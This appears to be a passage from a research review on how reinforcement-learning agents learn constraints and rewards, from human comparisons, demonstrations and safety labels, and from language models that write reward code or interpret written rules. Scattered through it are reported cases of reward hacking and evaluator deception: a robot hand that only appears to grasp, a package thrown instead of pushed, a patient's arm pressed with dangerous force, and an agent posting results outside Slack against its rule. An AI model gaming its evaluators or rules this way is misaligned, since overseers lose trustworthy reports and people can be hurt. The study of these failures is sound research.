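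The standard benchmark tasks are better evidence that the judge needs little skill. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read one or two sentences about each task and then compared clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward, although one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks. On one task, the contractors' instructions were to prefer a robot that was "standing upright", and their judgments helped more than the hand-written bonus for the same thing. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

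Some requirements are clearly better written by hand than learned from human feedback. An engineer can limit a robot's motor torque in one line of code, but a person watching a video of the robot cannot see torque. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on high torque that the usual rewards for these robots include.

### When the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the network has to estimate the reward in situations that nobody has judged. Where the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those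 situations out.

The comparisons in that test came from a program with access to the real score, so human error cannot explain this result. The learned reward was another imperfect proxy, and the agent exploited it as it would exploit a hand-written one. Pong's score is trivial to write down, so in this case learning the reward worked less well than writing it by hand.

The remedy is to keep asking people to compare clips as the agent's behaviour changes. Leike and colleagues estimate that a person must review about 0.1% of that behaviour, but this can still mean thousands of pairs of clips. If an agent continued to learn after its release, people would have to keep judging its behaviour for as long as it learned.

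More feedback does not help if the judges are mistaken. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges approved, and training reinforced this behavior. The researchers added thick white lines to the image to make depth easier to judge. As with a faulty written reward, someone had to notice the problem before the researchers could address it.

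### Inferring a rule from what an expert avoids

A person can also show an agent how to do a task. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert takes the upper bridge, even though it earns less reward. From this, a program can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

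The method looks for the rule that makes the expert's behaviour most probable. Let D be a set of demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, and C a set of forbidden combinations of state and action. Then

p(D | C) = Πᵢ exp(β r(τᵢ)) · 1_C(τᵢ) / Z_C.

Here r(τ) is the known reward of a trajectory, and β is how reliably the expert picks high-reward trajectories. The factor 1_C is 1 if the trajectory obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Z_C is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over every trajectory the rule allows. A rule that forbids anything the expert did has a probability of zero. Excluding a high-reward trajectory that the expert didn't take makes Z_C smaller, which makes the expert's choice more probable.

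Suppose crossing the lower bridge gives a reward of 3, crossing the upper bridge gives 1, and wading through a swamp gives −3. With β = 1, an expert takes the upper bridge in all ten demonstrations.

| What the rule forbids | Probability of one upper-bridge crossing | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.119 | Less than one in a billion |
| The lower bridge | 0.982 | 0.83 |
| The swamp | 0.119 | Less than one in a billion |
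| The lower bridge and the swamp | 1 | 1 |

The rule that forbids everything the expert did not do always gets the highest probability. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for forbidding things, so the program searches for a small set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations. The designer sets the penalty's weight.

Real robots have too many states for a table like this, so a neural network estimates whether each step is allowed. An agent trains under that estimate, with a Lagrange multiplier enforcing the constraint. The network is then trained to forbid steps that the agent takes but the expert doesn't, and the cycle repeats.

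Anwar and colleagues tested this on a small track where an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a golden tile. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but an ordinary agent stepped back and forth on one tile. They also used two simulated robots, one of which has a state of 113 numbers. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the hidden rule forbade positions more than 3 units behind the origin. In all three cases the method matched the expert's performance. A plain classifier, trained once to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

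A variant of an established imitation method did equally well on these tasks, but when the researchers gave the learned constraints to other robots, only agents that used constraints from the new method reached expert level. Agents that used the other two sets of constraints broke no rules but earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint, apparently because those constraints forbade too much. For one of the new robots, Anwar and colleagues first had to retrain the network on position alone, because the robots' other measurements did not correspond, and this meant telling the program which two numbers mattered.

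The experiments show that a program can recover a hidden rule from behaviour, even with a complicated robot. But the rule "stay in front of −3" takes only one line of code, so the experiments do not show that learning it is better than writing it by hand.

### Rules that nobody is tempted to break

Demonstrations give little evidence about a constraint that the expert has no reason to break. If the swamp is full of crocodiles, the expert still takes the upper bridge every time, just as she would if the swamp were only muddy. In the table, forbidding the lower bridge makes the ten demonstrations more than a billion times as probable. Forbidding the swamp as well raises their probability only from 0.83 to 1, and a modest penalty on extra prohibitions would cancel that gain. If the owner later changes the reward, for example by asking the agent to collect something from the swamp, the learned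 constraint will not stop the agent from going in. Similarly, if a car learns from rush-hour recordings in which traffic never moves faster than 40 kilometres an hour, it cannot tell whether the speed limit is 50 or 60, and it will need to know when the road is empty.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses equations that an optimal demonstration must satisfy. In these equations, c is the constraint function, with c ≤ 0 meaning that a step is allowed, and λ is the constraint's multiplier. One condition is that λ · c = 0 at every step. Where the expert stays strictly inside the limit, c is below zero, so λ must be zero. The constraint then drops out of the equations, and the demonstration satisfies them just as it would if there were no constraint.

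A slightly different form of inverse constraint learning has the same limitation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the learned constraint as the function that best separates the states a reward-seeking policy visits from those the expert visits, so states that neither visits contribute nothing to the constraint.

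Zhang and colleagues' program learns how a robot moves, then computes small variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Because the expert passed these up, the program treats them as evidence of a constraint. No robot has to break a rule to provide this evidence. In simulation, the method produced safer behaviour from less data than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings. But it cannot detect a danger, such as crocodiles in a swamp, if crossing the swamp would earn no extra reward. It also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. If a driver takes a slow street out of habit, the program may conclude that the faster one is forbidden.

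A designer could instead ask for demonstrations in which the doubtful region is tempting, such as a trip from one side of the swamp to the other. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tests an active-learning approach on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm with seven joints. If the demonstrations don't show whether the region is off limits, the designer has to decide how cautious the agent should be. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, build this decision into their algorithm, which balances caution against favouring rewarding trajectories that may include unsafe steps.

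### Labelling behaviour as safe or unsafe

An evaluator who watches the agent can comment on behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, a method by Chirra and colleagues, the evaluator sees a whole trajectory and then labels each segment as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, so the program has to infer which steps made it unsafe.

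Let p(s, a) be the estimated probability that a step is safe. The probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of p over its steps. This product is hard to train on because it shrinks towards zero as segments get longer. If each of 500 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the whole segment is only 0.7% likely to be safe. When Chirra and colleagues trained on the product directly, the updates quickly vanished or became enormous.

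They therefore use a surrogate loss, a replacement for the quantity that training minimises. For an unsafe segment, it swaps the term 1 − Πp for Π(1 − p). In effect, every step inherits the label of its segment, and the network learns to classify single steps from partly wrong labels. The best possible estimate then has a simple form:

p*(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b),

where d_g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and d_b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The learned cost is 1 if p* is below ½, and 0 otherwise.

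Suppose a car passes a stretch of open road in 8 safe segments and 2 unsafe ones. The road's estimate is 8/10 = 0.8, so the program allows it. Suppose the car also passes a harmless lay-by, just before a blind bend where it often overtakes, in 1 safe segment and 4 unsafe ones. The lay-by's estimate is 1/5 = 0.2, so the program forbids it. The dangerous overtaking never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0.

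If the labels are correct and cover every state, the learned cost therefore errs only on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within its limit under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. The cautious errors can persist, though, because an agent that avoids the lay-by never collects the evidence that would show it is safe. Shorter segments make these errors rarer, and single-step labels remove them.

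The guarantee does not hold if the labelling is careless. If the evaluator overlooks tailgating in six out of ten segments, the estimate for tailgating can reach 0.6, and the program will allow it.

To save the evaluator's time, the program requests feedback only on novel trajectories, which contain at least a set number of states unlike any that have already received feedback. This directs queries to the situations where the Pong agent's reward failed, and makes queries less frequent as the agent's behaviour settles. In a test with about 2,000 queries, selecting novel trajectories worked better than selecting trajectories at random or selecting those for which the network's output was least certain.

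On seven of eleven benchmark tasks, agents with the learned cost earned at least about 80% as much reward as the best agent with the true cost. A simulated walking robot with the learned cost scored 2,783 and broke its speed limit in 0.05% of steps, while the best agent with the true cost scored 2,947. Chirra and colleagues also reused a cost learned with a simple robot to train a four-legged one on the same tasks, without further feedback. The four-legged robot kept to the rules about as well as one trained on the true cost but earned somewhat less reward.

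The amount of labelling differed enormously between tasks.

| Task | Trajectories shown | Labels per trajectory | Total labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a robot between two lines | 890 | 1 | 890 |
| Keep a walking robot under a speed limit | 4,170 | 1 | 4,170 |
| Drive past a blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 624,200 |
| Reach a goal without hitting obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7.9 million |

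One label per trajectory was enough for limits on position and speed, which are the easiest rules to write. Driving, the example that motivated the method, needed a label for every step. An untrained driver was so unsafe that any long segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the network could not have learned from those labels. At one label a second, labelling the blocked-road scenario would take a person more than 170 hours. Marking the start and end of each unsafe stretch on a video might be much faster, but the experiments did not test this.

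### Correct rankings with the wrong average

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines comparisons with a safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory. The labels show where behaviour stops being acceptable, which comparisons alone do not, so the program can learn that threshold along with the cost.

Li and colleagues found that a cost learned this way can rank every trajectory correctly and still underestimate the average cost. One accident often leads to more, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Suppose a driving policy's average cost may not exceed 5. Nine drives have a cost of 2 each, and a tenth, in which one collision sets off several others, has a cost of 60. The average is 7.8, which is over the limit. A learned model might give the nine drives a cost of 2 and the tenth a cost of 10. It ranks the drives correctly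 and puts each one on the right side of the limit, but the average is now 2.8, so the policy appears to meet the constraint.

Their correction is a margin called a dead zone, which requires unsafe trajectories to score well above the threshold, not just above it. This raises the highest costs. They compared the result with Chirra and colleagues' method and with a standard comparison model. Each entry below gives the average true cost, then the task return.

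| Task and cost limit | True cost known | Li and colleagues | Chirra and colleagues | Standard comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 20.7; 23.5 | 18.5; 23.4 | 8.2; 5.8 | 27.0; 24.3 |
| Push a box, 35 | 36.2; 4.8 | 34.9; 3.2 | 20.1; 1.1 | 41.9; 4.1 |
| Press buttons, 40 | 38.3; 9.0 | 37.5; 8.7 | 4.3; −2.0 | 50.8; 9.0 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks. Chirra and colleagues' method stayed far below it but made little progress on the tasks, as one would expect from a cost function that forbids harmless behavior. The comparison may put their method at a disadvantage, since every method was allowed only 20,000 queries, while the original trials of their method used millions of single-step labels on similar tasks.

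The new method has its own settings, including a margin and the weight on a term in the training formula that spreads out the learned costs. A margin of 1 worked well, while 2 made the agent too cautious. Raising the weight tenfold cut the return on the first task from 23.4 to 6.5. The program can adjust the margin during later training, but a person has to choose the weight.

People's judgments also mix safety with taste. Passengers who agree about near misses may still disagree about how fast a car should go. Lin and Brown (2026) prove in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that a single reward learned from such a crowd will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if everyone dislikes danger enough. For instance, if a trajectory has 50 steps and taste changes the reward by at most 1 point a step, everyone's penalty for an unsafe step must be more than 100 points.

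However, the learned reward also reflects the preferences of whoever supplies most of the data. In one of Lin and Brown's tests, a majority who preferred standing still to running contributed ten times as much data as the others, and the learned reward favoured slow movement. Adding such a reward to a new task's reward would slow the agent down for reasons unrelated to safety. The designer would also have to decide how to weight the two rewards, which is the same problem that penalties pose. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills that the crowd approves of and train the agent to combine them for the new task. This substantially reduced safety violations without an explicit safety signal, and the agents performed the tasks about as well as those trained with one.

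### Who did the judging

Most of these experiments do not support the claim that people can recognise constraints they cannot write down, because the judgments in them did not come from people.

| Experiment | Source of the feedback or demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | The researchers |
| Christiano and colleagues, benchmark tasks | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, endless rallies in Pong | A program that knew the score |
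| Anwar and colleagues | An expert agent that obeyed a coded rule |
| Chirra and colleagues | A script that read the true cost |
| Li and colleagues, robots and driving | A program that read the true cost |
| Li and colleagues, language model | People, through an existing data set |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trajectories computed under the true constraint |

A programmed judge needs a cost that somebody has already coded. In the driving tasks that Chirra and colleagues used, the script counted another car as too close if it was inside an ellipse about twice as long as wide. It also checked for speeding, leaving the road and driving backwards. It had no separate check for aggressive lane changes, the paper's opening example, and could not have judged aggression unless someone had first defined it.

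Such experiments are still useful because they let researchers measure how closely a learned constraint matches the real one, which is possible only when the real one exists in code. They also give a rough idea of how many answers a method needs, though the number is likely to be higher with people. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human feedback was between half as efficient and just as efficient as feedback from a program. Those tasks had clear aims, such as moving forwards. People judging whether driving is aggressive would probably disagree more. Li and colleagues assume that feedback contains no errors or inconsistencies. Chirra and colleagues call for trials with real people.

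In a direct test of written against learned costs, engineers would spend a few days writing a cost for aggressive driving while a group of drivers spent the same time labeling clips. Researchers would train a car on each result, and other drivers would rate the two blind. None of these experiments did this, though the backflip experiment comes closest. Li and colleagues' language-model test at least used human labels for a quality that is hard to define. Their model won 82% of comparisons on harmlessness, against 77% for an earlier method that learns costs from the same kind of data. But both methods were learned and another language model did the judging, so the result is little help in judging written rules.

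### What people still design, and what they can no longer read

Learning a constraint removes one formula from the designer's work and leaves many other choices:

- The task reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning reads every sacrifice of reward as evidence of a rule. If the reward leaves out comfort, an expert who brakes gently for comfort will seem to be obeying a prohibition.
- The threshold. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows it, and Anwar and colleagues set it close to zero. Li and colleagues learn it, but only because their judge applies a limit when labelling.
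- The length of a clip or segment. Long segments save labels but make harmless behaviour look guilty.
- The inputs. A network that receives only position cannot learn a rule about speed.
- The simulator. Most of these methods let an agent break rules in simulation in order to learn them, so the simulator has to contain whatever the rules are about.
- The question. Contractors judged what their one or two sentences of instructions asked about.

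Most of these choices require an engineer, so running the learning process still takes specialised skill, but someone who has never programmed can describe the behaviour to be learned.

An inspector also cannot read a learned constraint and check it against the logs, as she could a written rule. Li and colleagues' cost function is a small network, but it still has roughly ten thousand weights, none of which corresponds to a clause in a rule. An inspector can feed it examples to see what it forbids, but this covers only the examples she thinks of. Chirra and colleagues checked their cost function by plotting it against the true cost, which is unavailable in the cases where learning is most needed. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because an engineer can change one number in a written rule, whereas a learned one needs new labels and more training, which may change its output in other cases.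 Keeping the labelled clips would let an inspector see what the judges approved, but not what the network learned from them.

When an engineer knows what kind of rule she wants but not its numbers, she can use a version of Zhang and colleagues' method to learn the numbers from demonstrations. For example, she might specify that a robot must stay outside some circle and let the program work out the centre and radius. Anyone can read and check the resulting rule. Nobody has yet specified the form of such a rule for aggressive driving.

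## Experiments in which language models write the reward code or apply a written rule

When a constraint is learned from people's judgments, they don't have to code it, but the result is a network that nobody can read. Large language models offer two other ways to avoid coding by hand. A model can turn a description in ordinary language into reward code, which an engineer can still read and correct, or it can interpret a rule written in ordinary language while the agent learns or acts.

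### Automated trial and error

Most experts find a reward by trial and error, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated that work. Their program, also called Eureka, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each one.
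3. A separate task score, such as the share of attempts that succeed, measures how well each agent does.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, Eureka runs five separate searches of five rounds each, trying up to 400 rewards in total. The record of the terms matters because a low score alone doesn't show which part of a reward failed. When Ma and colleagues left the record out, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

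The Eureka paper compares Eureka with human experts on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. The experts' rewards were the ones supplied with the tasks, written by active reinforcement learning researchers. The paper reports that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the paper also reports that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is the same percentage.

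The training settings favoured the experts because they had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But Eureka selected its rewards by the same task score used in the comparison, and few people would try 400 rewards for one task, as Eureka did. The participants who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty tried about four each. Part of Eureka's gain may therefore come from trying more rewards rather than from better ideas.

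The code remains readable, so an engineer can find some mistakes by reading a single line. In one of the paper's examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 revised its first attempt by changing a constant, replacing the formula for the distance between fingers and object, and adding a penalty for turning the object too fast. The penalty applies when the speed v exceeds 0.5, and it equals exp(−5(v − 0.5)). It falls from 0.61 at v = 0.6 to 0.007 at v = 1.5, although its name suggests that it should grow with speed.

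Ma and colleagues also started some of Eureka's searches from an expert's reward. On every task they tried, the resulting reward was better than both the expert's and the one Eureka had found alone, even when the expert's was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. This fits the case of the participants who chose sensible-looking values for hunger and thirst but taught an agent to drink forever. If so, a language model can supply much of the specialised skill and leave the person to contribute common sense.

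Eureka still needs a person to write a task score. For 20 of the 29 tasks, the score was a yes-or-no test of success, but nobody has such a test for aggressive driving. Ma and colleagues therefore tried replacing the automatic record with a person's written comments on the agent's behaviour to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Twenty people unfamiliar with the system then compared videos of this humanoid and one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with the comments, although it ran slightly slower. The comparison covers only one behaviour, but it suggests that someone who cannot write a reward can still improve one by describing what looks wrong.

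### A package thrown to its destination

A task score can also omit how the agent should do the task. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With a reward written by Eureka, the robot threw the package. A throw counts as a success because the test checks only where the package ends up.

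Their program, Reward Design Agent, adds a step in which a model examines video. GPT-5, a later model that can interpret images, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After each training run, it scores the video from 0 to 1 on every subtask and gives reasons, then uses this feedback to revise the subtasks and the code. In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5, then rewrote the code so that the reward for forward movement depends on the weaker of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0, the robot now earns nothing for moving the package.

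Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the finished behaviour matched the instruction. On the package task, the robot was already delivering the package every time in an early round, but its rating kept rising, from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. Eureka was rated 0.28 on this task, and the benchmark's hand-written reward 0.08. Averaged over four humanoid tasks, the ratings were 0.70 for Reward Design Agent, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the hand-written rewards. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks the gap was smaller, with 0.95 for Reward Design Agent and 0.87 for Eureka.

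These ratings are weaker evidence than ratings from a panel of people. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer and may miss the same faults, in which case the search would produce behaviour that the model rates highly but people would not. The program also has trouble when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

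Another successor, *RF-Agent* (2026), changes the search itself by arranging the rewards it has tried as a tree, to make better use of earlier attempts. It reports better results than previous methods. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues more broadly that descriptions in words can replace hand-written rewards. It calls the sentence "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" more expressive than any scalar function (one that returns a single number). But in the approach it recommends, a language model translates the sentence into reward code that returns a single number at each step, so the limits on what such a reward can express still apply. The code must also set how much efficiency is worth a given risk of collision, which the sentence leaves open.

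### Six methods under the same conditions

Claims of this kind are hard to compare, because each research group uses its own tasks, language model and training algorithm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, puts the methods into a common framework. Iterative reward design is the cycle of proposing a reward, training an agent on it, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward. Inverse reward design is a different method, which treats a finished reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

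The researchers compared six published methods, including Eureka, RF-Agent and Reward Design Agent. They used 21 simulated tasks: ten for a robot arm, five simple movement or balancing tasks, four in which a robot physically assists a person, and two in which a humanoid has to walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and within each set of tasks, all methods used the same training algorithm. Five methods trained 40 agents per search. The sixth trained four, and the researchers ran it only on the arm and movement tasks.

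REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and recombines the better ones, did best on every set of tasks except the humanoid ones, where Reward Design Agent was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat its rivals by a clear margin. Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the revisions mainly adjust the weights. On the humanoid tasks, one search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

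To find out which features of the methods matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time and tested them on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of the agent that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before the language model receives it
- ranking rewards by whether the agent succeeds at the task
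- including four turns of earlier conversation in the language model's instructions.

The other 26, including advice on reward engineering and access to the simulator's source code, had small or inconclusive effects. With 30 comparisons, chance alone could produce about one apparent benefit, so not all four may be real. Nine tasks are also too few to rule out small benefits from the rest.

The researchers then started from Reward Design Agent and tried 24 configurations, mostly changing one feature at a time. The two new methods that resulted ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and also when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development. People's intuitions about how to automate reward design seem to need as much testing as their intuitions about rewards.

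The search improved the agents without making their rewards more like the hand-written reference rewards supplied with the benchmarks. The researchers tested four methods on ten robot-arm tasks and measured how the distance between the agents' rewards and the reference rewards changed from the first round to the last. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. A reward can train an agent well without being a good statement of the task, which supports Booth and colleagues' advice to write one reward for training the agent and another for stating the task.

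### High scores and strange movements

Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips of the trained agents without knowing which method had produced each clip. They scored completion (whether the agent achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the benchmark scores put the clips in the same order.

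| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple movement | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On the assistance tasks, the raters were often too generous because they could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching the person. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

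Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. Training sometimes produces odd behaviour even when the reward is sound, so the researchers also scripted two movements by hand. In one, the robot hopped while facing backwards, and in the other it rocked in place. Both earned rewards comparable to the trained agents' rewards.

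People wrote that reference reward. For walking, it multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which describes how a person moves their legs. Four of the methods used it to choose between candidate rewards on the humanoid tasks, so their searches could exploit whatever it left out. This does not fully explain the results, because no method consistently combined success with naturalness on the humanoid or assistance tasks, including Reward Design Agent, which never used the reference reward during its search.

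The most worrying case was a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force but no separate limit on it, although such a limit would be easy to write by hand. The robot did, however, score poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences, which is also code.

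### What two raters can establish

The raters' scores correlated more strongly for completion (0.83) than for naturalness (0.54), but the raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. If the clips are independent, the 95% ranges are roughly 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness. These ranges overlap, so the difference is suggestive at best. Correlation also doesn't measure exact agreement, which was more common for naturalness (53% of shared clips) than for completion (42%).

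Raters' consistency and confidence also suggest that naturalness is harder to judge than completion. When raters unknowingly scored the same clips twice, the correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for the robot arm and 47% for the assistance tasks.

The two raters helped design the study, but their ratings can still show that high scores and obviously wrong behaviour sometimes occur together, because a few clear examples are enough for that. Of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, and they had high confidence in every one. A larger panel would be unlikely to accept hopping backwards as a normal walk. The force on the patient's arm is a physical measurement, so it doesn't depend on the raters. However, two people cannot represent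 patients, passengers or the public, or settle which of two similar movements most people would find more natural.

Of 75 clips that scored high for completion, 11 (15%) scored very low for naturalness, so most of the successful agents did not look bizarre. The 15% is not an estimate of how often successful agents look bizarre in general, because the researchers chose the clips to cover a range of benchmark scores.

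The same study tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge of completion. For low-scoring agents, its scores were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were. For high-scoring agents, its scores were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A program that relies on this judge may get less useful guidance as its agents improve. The model also scored clips where the camera angle hid the result. The human raters noticed the problem, and the researchers filmed those clips again. Human judges had earlier missed a similar problem, when a robot hand only appeared to be holding an object.

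### Sentences that become forbidden squares

The owner of a household robot may want to forbid something without writing a reward or reading code. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained agents to follow prohibitions in English. Their example of what this saves is the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", which in formal notation becomes

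Σₜ 1(sₜ is lava) × 1(no earlier state is water) = 0.

Each 1( ) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the steps that break the rule.

Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 984 constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot, of three kinds:

- Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter something, for example lava at most five times.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, for example more than two steps from water.
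- Sequential constraints take effect after an event, for example no water after walking on grass.

The agent consists of two neural networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, receives the sentence and the agent's view of the surrounding squares. It outputs a mask marking which squares are forbidden, and the number of violations the sentence permits. For the lava example, it should mark the lava squares and return 5. For sequential constraints, it also has a memory, so that it starts to mark water as forbidden once the agent has crossed grass. The second, the policy network, uses the view, the mask and a running count of violations to choose an action.

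Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter on the trajectories of an agent that moved at random, then trained the policy. They tested the agent on sentences it had not seen before and changed the reward. In the grid world, for example, the reward for a key changed from 3 points to -3. The agent had to learn the new task while still obeying the sentences, without any signal when it broke one. It could also follow several constraints at once, because the program can add their masks together.

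The agent with a separate interpreter usually earned more reward and broke fewer rules than a network that processed the sentence and the view together. The paper reports up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and 1.8 times fewer violations. It also describes the benchmark as far from solved, especially for complicated sentences and tasks that need planning or memory.

The experiment shows that a program can recover a constraint from many different wordings, but each constraint had already been written in code. The workers received a picture, the thing to avoid and the number or event involved, and put these into words. The interpreter learned from masks and numbers calculated from the coded cost function. The test sentences were new, but the possible constraints were the same as in training. Nobody asked the agent not to be aggressive or clumsy, and with this method somebody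 would first have had to mark which squares or movements count as clumsy. The method is still useful because one developer can code the constraints once and many users can then choose among them in their own words.

### Learning the rule from good and bad examples

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose a method in which developers would supply examples of good and bad behaviour instead of writing the constraint in advance. The examples might include a correct answer and an answer that is wrong and insulting. A program would use them to infer a reward and a set of constraints in ordinary language, then train the agent to earn reward within those constraints, with extra weight on the worst cases. This could combine the advantages of learning from examples with a rule that people can read.

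The experiment tests much less than the proposal describes. An agent has to cross a five-by-five grid without entering a danger square, and a second danger square appears partway through training. The agent receives its position as a sentence, but the learned constraint is a set of 100 probabilities, one for each combination of square and direction, rather than a rule in words. Chua and colleagues compared the learned constraint with a hand-coded constraint and with no constraint, using a simple agent and one built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The table gives the results after the second danger square appeared.

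| Agent | Constraint | Safe arrivals | Violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 19% | 2.59 |
| Simple | Hand-coded | 21% | 1.86 |
| Simple | Learned | 23% | 1.52 |
| DistilBERT | None | 29% | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT | Hand-coded | 90% | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 20% | 0 |

For the simple agent, results varied so much across the ten trials that the gap between the learned and hand-coded constraints could be due to chance. The DistilBERT agent had zero violations, which Chua and colleagues emphasise, but it also seldom reached its goal. The spread of its results suggests that it always reached the goal in two trials and never in the other eight. An agent can also avoid violations by staying near the start. The hand-coded constraint allowed a few violations but was far more useful, as expected when the rule is a list of dangerous squares.

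Chua and colleagues also describe a function M that turns a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost. Once the rule is written, the difficult part is M, which has to distinguish a patient's diagnosis from the name of a hospital, and a customer's own address from somebody else's. The grid experiment doesn't test distinctions like these.

### When a model's reading becomes the reward

Developers have trained language models on written principles for several years. In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model uses a written principle to compare two answers, and its choices replace human comparisons. In training with rubrics, a grader model scores an answer against a list of separate requirements, and the scores serve as the reward. An ordinary employee can write or correct such a list, but the agent is rewarded for satisfying the grader's interpretation of it, which may differ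 from the author's.

Reward Design Agent works similarly, because its subtasks serve as a rubric for video. Lee and colleagues measured what each part contributed on two tasks. Adding the model's analysis of the videos raised the alignment rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks raised it only to 0.84, but also improved the success rate from 0.83 to 1. Most of the gain in alignment therefore came from analysing the videos rather than from listing the requirements in more detail.

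*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, including asking the same grader several times to reduce inconsistent readings, and found no clear benefit from this repetition. Repetition averages out random differences between ratings, but it does not correct an error that the model makes every time. If the grader always accepts a push with the torso as a push with the hands, asking it ten times will not correct the mistake. Training makes such errors matter more because it rewards the agent for finding them. Even when an agent reads a rule correctly, it may not follow it, as with the agent that posted its results outside Slack.

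### Correcting a car in words

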